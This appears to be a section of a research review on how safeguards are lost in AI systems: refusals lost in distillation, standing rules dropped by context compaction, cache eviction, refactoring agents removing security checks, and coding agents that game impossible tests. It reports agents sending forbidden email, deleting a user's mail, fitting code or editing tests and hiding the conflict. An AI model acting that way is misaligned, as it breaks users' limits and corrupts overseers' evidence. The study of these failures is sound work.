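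Most likely, then, a behavior carries over if it affects the teacher's answers to the chosen prompts, even in ways a reader wouldn't notice, and is lost if it stays inactive on them. The evidence is still thin, because the teacher with the trigger phrase had learned its behavior only weakly, and Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the deletion habit in their other examples. Transfer also depends on how closely the teacher and student models match. With a Llama teacher, destructive choices rose by 34 points in a student built from the same model but by 9 points in a Qwen student.

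This rule concerns what a student copies. Whether the student keeps refusals it already had depends on how training changes its existing weights, and the results above suggest that the format matters, as does how far the examples differ from what the student would have written. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* by Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), a theoretical paper, leaves out the side effect that training can have on existing refusals. In its equations, a student improves if its teacher clearly separates the ordinary requests it answers from the hazardous ones it refuses. The teacher's influence is separate for each type of request, so training on ordinary requests alone would leave refusals unchanged, but Budathoki and colleagues found that such training can weaken them.

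### When developers want the omission

Sometimes developers want the student to lack a behavior. Ordinary unlearning often only suppresses a hazardous ability, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses distillation to keep such abilities out of the student.

Their first experiment shows that the student's starting point matters, because matching the teacher's outputs can hide an ability the student already has without removing it. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another, the teacher, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the teacher's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both came to behave almost exactly like the teacher. But when the researchers then trained all three on Korean, the student that had started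 from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other student, which was about as slow as the teacher.

The researchers then distilled a teacher that had unlearned Korean into a student with random weights, which again made Korean much harder to recover. The student saw Korean text in training, but the teacher's predictions for that text no longer showed any skill in the language. The omission was therefore in the teacher's answers, not in the choice of prompts as in Budathoki and colleagues' experiment.

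Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distillation:

new weights = (1 − a) × old weights + a × b × random noise

Setting a = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting a = b = 1 replaces its weights with random ones. More damage made the ability harder to relearn but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60% to 80% of the computation. On Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered a general knowledge score by 4.88% on average. The researchers suspect they distilled on too little data, equal to 0.015% of the model's original training text.

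The same procedure could remove refusals. A student that starts from random weights has neither the hazardous ability nor the safety training, and partly damaging the weights instead may weaken both. Developers who want to remove the ability but keep the safety training would need to include harmful requests among the prompts and check that the teacher clearly refuses them. Retraining on refusals similarly restored refusal behavior in depth-pruned models. Lee and colleagues measured the lost abilities and general performance, but not refusals.

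## Context compaction: rules dropped when an agent's history is shortened

Context compaction shortens the text that a model works from without changing the model's weights. An agent's rules from a user or company often exist only in that text, so a summary that omits a rule deletes it.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The model has no other record of the session, so at every step the harness sends it the history so far: the user's instructions, the agent's earlier actions and the output of each command. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses step in when the history fills about 90% to 95% of the window. The harness has a model summarize the work, then discards the history and lets the agent continue from the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes starting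 this process on request or at a set number of tokens, and an option to keep the latest turns word for word, which doesn't help preserve a rule given at the start of a long session.

When the context fills up again, the summarizer works from its previous summary. A rule missing from the first summary therefore usually stays missing unless somebody repeats it.

### Why a standing rule looks like old text

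What a summarizer treats as important depends largely on its prompt. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 such prompts from public agent systems. Eighteen included instructions to record the decisions made so far, 17 the remaining work, and 18 the user's goals or constraints. Nine had no instruction of any kind to record goals or constraints.

In the earlier definition, m is whether the agent can continue its task, and C is the next few steps. A ban on emailing outsiders doesn't affect m while the agent is reading files. The ban is also among the oldest text in the history, and obeying it leaves little evidence there because not sending an email creates no record. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such instructions side constraints. Removing one leaves the goal of the task intact but changes which actions are acceptable.

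Some rules are worded as statements of fact. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent whose history includes the line "Patient is allergic to penicillin." If a summary omits that line, the agent may recommend amoxicillin, a related antibiotic. The researchers also had a language model classify 564 safety sentences from the labels of 30 drugs. It classified about half as statements of fact and 22.5% as commands.

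### A forbidden email after a summary

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an office assistant with one standing rule in its memory, never to send email outside the company. Early in the session, a user asks it to forward a contract draft to an outside lawyer. The agent refuses and sends the draft to someone inside the company instead. It then reads files and a long thread of data, and after a few thousand more tokens the harness compacts the history. The summary covers the state of the work but leaves out the rule. When the user repeats the request, the same model emails the contract to the lawyer.

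Chen built a benchmark of nine tasks on this pattern. Each session begins with a rule, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request for something the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total.

While the rule was visible, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule.

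| Model | Violations with no rule given | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |

DeepSeek did worse after compaction (16 violations in 27 episodes) than without any rule (10 in 27). Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal, but the difference could be chance.

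Chen made the benchmark deliberately harsh, with a tight word limit for the summaries and a forbidden request at the end of every session, so the 30% doesn't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary use. In a separate test, Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15. The share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. With repeated compaction, violations reached 78% after four rounds.

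The violation rate also depended on how the history was shortened. Dropping the oldest messages without summarizing them led to violations in 38% of episodes, while a method that always keeps the oldest turn led to none. With the summarizer from LangMem, an existing memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95% of 20 episodes and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

### Evidence that the missing rule is the cause

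For five of the models, a language-model judge checked whether each shortened history still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it was kept and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. But models that write careful summaries might also act more carefully, so this comparison alone doesn't show that losing the rule caused the violations.

Chen used GLM-5.1 to test whether the missing rule caused the violations. The model never broke a visible rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't the problem. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of episodes. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to 0%.

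Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the benchmark's five company-specific rules. Each cell below covers 15 episodes.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 had seemed immune in the main test, but it broke the rules in 53% of episodes when DeepSeek or Claude wrote the summary, so its good result had come from its own summaries. Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, drives the failure, but the table doesn't support so strong a claim. Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, so the agent's own caution still matters after a summary drops a rule.

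That caution comes from training, and it covers some rules much better than others. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. It raised them by only 6 points for four norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. A safety test that covers only general norms would therefore miss most of the increase.

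The effect of compaction also depends on where a rule is stored. Some harnesses preserve the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, instead of summarizing it. In a test with three models, compaction caused no additional violations of rules in a preserved system message. When the same rules came from other sources, violations rose by 50 points for a user's instruction, 45 for a memory entry and 33 for a tool's output.

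Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, similarly preserves some instruction files but not others. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, the file in a project's root folder persists across compaction, but rules that the agent loaded from a subfolder's instruction file are summarized away with the rest of the conversation. Chen proposes pinning rules so that the harness reinserts them after every compaction. Someone who can place text in an agent's history can also deliberately cause the agent to lose a rule.

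### Task scores that hide the loss

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in long coding and research tasks, using a single harness, OpenCode. They varied how much history an agent could build up before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed across this range, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to this limit. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce research papers, it scored about 0.60 at the higher settings and 0.38 at the lowest.

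In another benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Its prompt contains three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no implementation that derives from the original or wraps it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summarization prompt called for constraints that should persist.

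Part of that increase may come from a change in which models wrote the summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it compacted far less often, so it probably wrote few of the later summaries. This change doesn't affect the loss measured at the first summary.

Scores stay level after a compaction because the agent can recover most of what they depend on. The goal is fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent can reread the files on disk to see what it has already built. But those files don't include the rule against using the internet. The score is the number of tests the finished program passes, regardless of whether the agent followed the rules while writing it.

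Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions as they went. Language models extracted 269 constraints from the sessions and judged whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a second judge from another model family. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent may do or touch.

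Some agents cheated on ProgramBench, but they started before the first compaction, so dropped rules don't explain how the cheating began. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause rules to be dropped, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to include that rule in its summary.

### Asking the summarizer to keep the rules

Models can drop many safety rules when they shorten an agent's instructions, even when explicitly asked to keep every rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues took 20 sets of agent instructions from public code repositories and asked models to halve their length while keeping every safety rule and command verbatim. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using Claude Code's compaction prompt, kept 53% of the safety rules and 83% of the commands. After five rounds, 10% of the safety rules remained. Three other language models kept between 45% and 52% of the safety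 rules after one round. The scoring may exaggerate the losses, because the researchers cut off any output that exceeded the length limit and counted rules past the cutoff as lost.

Wang and colleagues placed one constraint in the first user message of histories of about 100,000 tokens or more. The compactors kept 17% of these constraints on average. Methods that keep only the last five turns, or delete individual tokens, kept practically none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of session.

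Many of these histories joined separate conversations, which may make a constraint look more off-task than it would in a real session. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that already appeared in the instructions for real coding tasks, and no compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

These results are much worse than the 81% retention that Salle and colleagues found in user sessions, partly because the studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the user sessions were feature requirements, which a summarizer needs in order to describe the task, while Wang and colleagues looked for conditions separate from the task's goal. Most of their compactors also used smaller, openly available models.

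Users have some influence over whether a constraint survives. Most compactors retained a constraint more often when it came late in the history, and the language models among them also did so when the user called it important. Shorter histories helped more. In sessions with tool use, retention reached about 90% when the history had only 10,000 tokens, but compacting that early would mean compacting more often.

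### An agent that deleted its user's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI researcher at Meta, described losing email to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Yue had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, ending the request with "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director*, 2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it began deleting messages from the real one. Yue wrote of being unable to stop it from a phone and having to run to the computer (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

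According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes that the larger inbox triggered a compaction and that the summary left out the original instruction. That could explain why the agent started deleting email, but not why it continued after Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

Wang and colleagues re-created the situation in 100 sessions with the open model gpt-oss-120b. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterward, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and the agent deleted email in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. About 37% of the sessions without the instruction therefore ended in a deletion, which is close to the 38% in Chen's benchmark, but the two tests differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

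Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, whereas restoring the rule in Chen's test reduced violations to zero. This may be because the summary had changed the task as well as dropping the instruction. In the session that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the summary had turned a request to suggest deletions into a task of deleting promotional messages and spam.

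Min and Chen found similar rewriting when they tested OpenClaw's summarizer on tasks in simulated apps. They traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure, and in 15 of them the agent had followed a summary entry that changed a constraint's meaning. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the friend the movie list, so the agent sent every title it had found.

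*Ghost in the Context* (2026) distinguishes such weakened rules from missing ones. A weakened rule can still read like a rule but allow actions that the original prohibited, so searching the summary for the rule's keywords may not reveal the problem.

Min and Chen's remedy is a filter that deletes any summary entry whose content didn't come from a tool's output or an earlier summary. The filter made agents more reliable overall, but it can also delete information they need. On one task, it deleted a note limiting a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the limit from the user's instruction, which remained visible, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs. Min and Chen add that in longer conversations the filter would have to count earlier user messages as a source, or it could delete a user's rule as unsupported.

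### Deleting tokens from the cache

A rule can also disappear from a model's working memory, the key-value cache, while its text remains in the prompt. Operators can shrink this cache by deleting entries instead of rounding them, a method researchers call eviction. Eviction methods choose which tokens to keep based on signs such as their position or how much attention they receive from other tokens.

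*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five methods of evicting cache entries on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt began with a rule not to reveal the instructions, followed by a directive about how to answer, such as which language to use. As the researchers evicted more of the prompt's cache, the models generally kept following the directive but began to reveal it when a user asked. At very high compression they revealed less, because they had lost too much of the text to repeat it. A benchmark that tested only whether the models followed the directive would have shown little damage over much of this range.

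The eviction methods that best preserved the directive did so partly by deleting more of the rule. When the researchers put the rule last, the models followed the directive much less well, so their order affected which one survived. One method deleted entries almost evenly from the directive and the rule but still performed badly, because it chose the wrong tokens within each. Chen, Geh and colleagues got better results by evicting evenly or by whitelisting chosen tokens.

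Heavy eviction can also cause failures that an ordinary quality check would catch. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) reports that methods without special protection deleted the markers that separate instructions from questions. The best of them kept 256 of about 1,920 tokens and reached only 12% of the full cache's output quality.

Eviction can't delete trained refusals the way it deletes a written rule, but it may still disturb them, and the evidence is mixed. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that safety declines at high compression ratios. Chen, Zhou and colleagues used a trained classifier and found refusals almost unchanged after eviction. When they repeated the test without a system message, the classifier's count stayed near its maximum, while keyword matching still showed a gap of 20 points. Losing the system message therefore can't fully explain why the models phrased their refusals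 differently.

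## Refactoring: validation and permission checks removed as clutter

Agents can also delete safeguards from software, often while tidying it. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) quotes a 1999 definition of refactoring by Martin Fowler and colleagues as "improving the internal structure of software without altering its external behavior". Examples include splitting a long function in two and merging two blocks that do the same thing. Removing a working safeguard doesn't fit this definition. But someone has to decide which behavior counts, and the usual checks don't cover much of what safeguards do.

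### Which behavior has to stay the same

Suppose a website lets people upload photos and rejects any file over 10 megabytes. An agent merges two upload functions and drops the size check. If the tests upload only small photos, they still pass. Few visitors ever try a larger file, so most notice nothing, but an attacker can now fill the site's disk.

Developers usually rely on tests, which run quickly but check only some of a program's behavior. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used a stricter check called differential fuzzing. A tool generates 1,000 or 2,000 inputs, runs the old and new programs on each, and counts the programs as different if any output differs. A random sample of inputs can still miss a rarely needed guard. Their tool also generated only inputs that met each program's stated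 requirements, so it would seldom trigger a check that rejects invalid input.

### Why defensive code resembles duplication

Defensive code handles conditions that shouldn't arise, and programmers often check the same value in several places in case one check fails. This function looks up a customer's orders:

```python
def find_orders(db, name):
    validate_user_input(name)
    return db.execute(
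        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the name separately from the command, so it can't run the name as part of the command. This blocks SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, so the validation call on the line above looks like a second defense against the same attack. The call may also reject names that are empty or far too long, but an editor who reads only this function can't tell.

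Tests are little help in catching these removals because they seldom run error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes, that AI agents submitted to open-source projects. In the accepted ones, tests missed 81% of the added Python lines that handled errors and 86% of the Java ones, although the Java sample had only 43 such lines. Tests missed just 16% of the Java lines that assigned a value to a variable.

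Removing a check can even clear a warning from some code-scanning tools. Bandit, a security scanner for Python, reports uses of `assert`, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Python skips these statements in optimized mode, so they are unreliable safeguards. But deleting an `assert` clears the warning, just as replacing it with an ordinary check does.

### Three safeguards lost during revision

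In the *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* study of March 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how security changes when a model repeatedly revises the same program. They wrote 24 small programs, half in Python and half in Java, averaging 124 lines. The programs covered databases, user input, logins, resource limits, cryptography and file paths, and each included defensive code and 5 to 20 tests.

A model revised each program ten times in response to requests for new features, better performance, stronger security or vague improvements. Across the four kinds of request and three models, there were 288 chains of revisions. The models were GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

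Chen and colleagues describe three losses in detail:

- The validation function that the model deleted when asked to "simplify the code" was `validate_user_input`, in a program that defended against SQL injection. The database queries still used placeholders.
- After a request to "optimize performance", the model replaced specific error handling with an empty block. The program now discarded errors silently, so its operators could no longer see that something had gone wrong.
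- After a request to "add an administrator shortcut", the model wrote a new path that bypassed the permission checks.

The administrator shortcut was a new feature, not a refactoring. The model may not have deleted any check, but a permission check doesn't protect a path that bypasses it.

Static scanners, which examine code without running it, reported no new problem in any of the three cases. They mostly look for known dangerous patterns, such as a database command assembled from user input, and deleting a check doesn't necessarily create one. In the first case, Semgrep and CodeQL found no injection flaw because the placeholders still prevented one. The empty error handler was valid code that matched no rule. Some scanners also trace how user input reaches sensitive operations, but this analysis didn't cover the shortcut.

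Scanners also don't include a project's own rules. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke project rules, such as a ban on certain kinds of code in a storage component. Nine free analysis tools with their standard settings found 8 of the 31. A commercial checker found all 31, but Wynter's company sells it.

### More hidden damage with a scanner

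Chen and colleagues used several measures of damage, which count different things:

| Measure | Who or what counted | Chains that ended worse, without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities of any severity | Semgrep | 43.7% (GPT-4o, in a preliminary study) |
| Critical and high-severity vulnerabilities | Semgrep | 4.2% to 10.5%, depending on the model |
| Reliability problems, such as unfinished functions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5% to 52.5%, depending on the model |
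| Hidden security problems, such as missing checks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% (GPT-5-Nano) |

The reliability figures are several times higher than the scanner's figures for serious vulnerabilities, but the difference doesn't measure hidden security damage, because an unfinished function may pose no security risk. The reliability figures are also inconsistent, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall rate (52.5%) is lower than its rates for Java (62.5%) and Python (58.1%), the only two languages in the study.

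The researchers then compared ways of protecting the programs, using GPT-5-Nano. One method scanned the programs with Semgrep after each round and rejected any revision that introduced vulnerabilities.

| Protection | More serious vulnerabilities | More hidden security problems | Lines added or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Scanning | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
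| Tests and scanning | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |

Scanning eliminated the increase in serious vulnerabilities that Semgrep could detect, but more chains ended with additional hidden problems than when there was no protection. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and then attempts larger, riskier changes.

The paper's own figures give little support for this explanation. The model changed slightly fewer lines with scanning than without protection. There was even more hidden damage with tests alone, where no scanner could give false confidence, and adding a scanner to the tests reduced it from 22.9% to 12.5%.

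The difference between 12.5% (12 of 96 chains) and 20.8% (20 of 96) could also be chance. If scanning had no effect and the chains were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight. The chains weren't fully independent, because four started from each program.

The count of hidden problems also relies on a language model's judgment. The researchers confirmed the three cases above by hand, but describe the overall measure as an indicator of trends, not an exact count. It supports the narrower conclusion that a clean scan doesn't prove a program kept its safeguards. The researchers' own system, which marks security-critical code and rejects revisions that remove it, reduced the hidden-damage rate to 2.1%.

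In Wynter's experiment, agents had to repair the planted defects, and some made a defect disappear by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added. Without the checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in 31 of 125 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 44 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13. With the checker's findings but no warning about deleted files, the counts were 29 for Sonnet, 17 for Fable and 19 for Haiku. The findings alone had no consistent effect on deletion, though these agents were deleting features and not safeguards. When the checker also warned about deleted files, the counts fell to 2 for Sonnet, 0 for Fable and 7 for Haiku.

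### How often refactorings change behavior

Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to speed up or simplify short Python programs. The simplification prompt told them to remove redundancy, or to return the program unchanged if they couldn't simplify it safely. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites produced a different output on at least one input. GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, did best. The programs' own tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites (22%).

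Newer models still make such mistakes in larger programs. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked agents using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to speed up existing code. When the agents kept the original programming language, 86.5% of their versions passed hidden tests of behavior. Many failures involved rare cases. One rewrite of a program that handles network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but broke some obscure rules for dividing networks.

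*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) examined 1,455 refactorings that language models made in real Java projects. An automated indicator flagged 19.9% as changing behavior, and 7.3% broke at least one other part of the project that used the code. The paper also classified 93.8% as high risk, which only means that they needed closer review. Targeted tests gave a clear result for just 65 refactorings, of which 60 passed.

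*REFINE*, a second study by Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), comes closer to counting lost checks. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each refactored 450 Java files to remove "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design. The number of smells fell by 68% to 73%. In an automatic comparison, 12.1% of the refactored files failed to preserve the original's conditional statements, and 5.2% failed to preserve its error handling. Some of these changes may be harmless, since two conditions can often be merged without changing what the program does.

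The same comparison reported that 42.9% of the results had lost critical assertions or failure calls, exactly 193 of 450 for each of the three models. Models that edited code in very different ways are unlikely to have failed equally often, so the figure may reflect a fault in the measurement or in their shared workflow.

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, 2026) found that agents break compatibility with existing code less often than people do overall, in 3.45% of pull requests, but the agents' rate rises to 6.72% for refactoring. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 refactoring requests from agents. Bandit found new security issues in 4.7% of the changed files. Developers accepted 73.5% of the requests, including 27 that introduced such issues.

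None of these studies counts removed safeguards. Breaking compatibility is a different problem, and a scanner can miss a deleted check. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examines agents' security-related pull requests and how people review them. *AIDev* (2026) describes a large collection of agents' pull requests and lists as an open question how often they introduce or reduce vulnerabilities. So there is no good estimate of how often agents remove needed checks in practice. An estimate would require finding the checks that each change removed and deciding whether anything else still did their job.

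### The case for deleting checks

Redundant checks can become inconsistent. A site might raise its upload limit in one place and still reject large files in another. Extra protection can also slow a program down. In one *FrontierRefactor* task, an agent's version of a Python program behaved correctly but ran at about 95% of the original speed because of redundant locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once.

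Models write some needless checks. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied successful code changes by 18 recent models, removing one block at a time and rerunning the task's tests. On a benchmark of real Python problems, an average of 11% of the blocks in a change could be removed without causing a test to fail.

They then ran 3,559 of these apparently redundant blocks on further inputs. Removing the block changed the program's behavior in 89% of cases, for example by letting an error through or hiding one. The other 11%, or about 390 blocks, were guards that did nothing or checks that duplicated others. Judged by the tests, a third of human-written blocks were also unneeded, but a stricter standard that took behavior into account reduced this to 3%.

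Goel and colleagues also tried deleting every block that wasn't needed to pass the tests available to the agent. This removed two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed under the stricter standard, and about one change in nine no longer solved its task. In a separate test, they asked the models to justify each part of their changes and drop what they couldn't justify. The models removed only about a third of the unneeded code, but two thirds of what they dropped was unneeded, and the deletions broke 1.8% of the changes.

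## Coding agents that delete or weaken tests and logs

In most of the cases so far, an optimizer removed a part because the part seemed to do nothing. A failing test is different because it lowers the optimizer's score. If developers judge a coding agent by a test suite, the agent can raise its score by fixing the program or, if it can edit the tests, by changing them instead.

Suppose a shop's program has ten tests, including this one for a 25% discount on a price of 80:

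```python
def test_discount():
    assert discounted_price(80, 25) == 60
```

The program returns 55, so this test fails while the other nine pass. Correcting the calculation would make every test pass, but so would any of these changes, all of which leave the calculation wrong:

- Deleting the test leaves nine tests, all of which pass.
- Marking the test as skipped tells the test runner to ignore it.
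- Loosening the assertion might mean requiring only that the price be below 80.
- Fitting the code to the expected value makes the function return 60 for this price and discount and wrong answers for others.

When a coding agent deletes, skips or loosens a test, later mistakes can get through as well as the current one. An agent can also leave the test in place and fit the code to the particular inputs it checks. Passing the test is then no longer evidence that the program works. Rerunning the original tests reveals failures hidden by deleting, skipping or loosening a test, but fitted code passes those tests too. To find fitted code, someone has to read it or try other inputs.

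### Tasks that no correct program can pass

To count such changes, researchers need tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) built them from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real open-source projects. In one version of each task, a language model changed a single expected value in the tests so that, for example, a function whose correct answer was 2 had to return 3. In another, it added an assertion that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also ran the altered tests on the known correct solution and on the unfixed program, and discarded any task that either passed.

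The researchers told the agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. They counted every run that passed all the tests as cheating, whether the agent had changed the tests or the program.

These results date from October 2025. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory assertions. On the contradictory tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. The models cheated much less on the puzzles, and GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of those with one wrong value.

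On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 often cheated without editing the test file, which making the tests read-only can't prevent.

The instructions greatly affected how often agents cheated. On the contradictory puzzles, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest prompt. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, giving agents an explicit option to end the task by flagging it for a person lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

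### Rates for 2026 models

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test on seven newer models in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 short Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

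| Model | Attempts with cheating | Edited the tests | Fitted the code | Clearly explained the conflict after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 9 | 69 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 18 | 65 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 0 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 0 | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 | 120 | 0 |

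Agents edited the tests in only 27 (about 6%) of the 467 attempts that involved cheating. In the other 440, they left the tests intact and made the program wrong. A high cheating rate in this kind of benchmark therefore doesn't mean that agents often delete tests.

The agents could not both follow the specification and get the task accepted, and their instructions did not say which took priority. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave the contradictory test failing and report it, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The rates in the table therefore depend heavily on how a model resolves this conflict when its instructions do not.

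The unclear instructions don't explain why so many agents kept quiet about the conflict. Two language models that judged the agents' reasoning and final reports agreed that the agent had recognized the conflict in 97% of cheating attempts but had clearly explained it to the user in only 30%. Kimi K3 usually disclosed what it had done, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict clearly.

Training can make a model more likely to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where cheating could earn a reward, and its cheating rate on the impossible puzzles rose from 3% to 38%. Other copies of the model also learned to cheat, even though the researchers had first taught them a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation.

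### Correcting a wrong test

A wrong test is a defect that a careful programmer would want to fix. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) points out that many of the cheating cases in ImpossibleBench are corrections of a wrong test, and calls this "arguably desirable behavior" even though it violates the instructions. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that inconsistent tests can lead agents to make repairs and disclose them. Its own benchmark avoids obvious contradictions, and its software tasks measure whether agents look for an existing solution, not whether they tamper with tests.

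The objection is strong when an agent is free to edit the tests, corrects the expected value and reports the change. It is weaker when someone has told the agent to leave the tests alone, because the agent can report the mistake without touching the file. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's study did so in 238 of 240 attempts. The person who gave the instruction may also know that the test is right and the specification is out of date. If the agent that writes the program also decides which tests are wrong, passing the tests is no longer independent evidence that the program works.

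The objection doesn't cover fitted code, which leaves the wrong test in place and makes the program wrong as well.

Gabor and colleagues also measured cheating on tasks that agents could solve honestly. They gave 154 hard puzzles to three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents hardcoded answers or tampered with the tests on 0.7% to 2.1% of the 145 puzzles with sound tests. The other nine puzzles had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the specification. The agents hardcoded answers to two to four of these, a much higher rate but from a very small sample.

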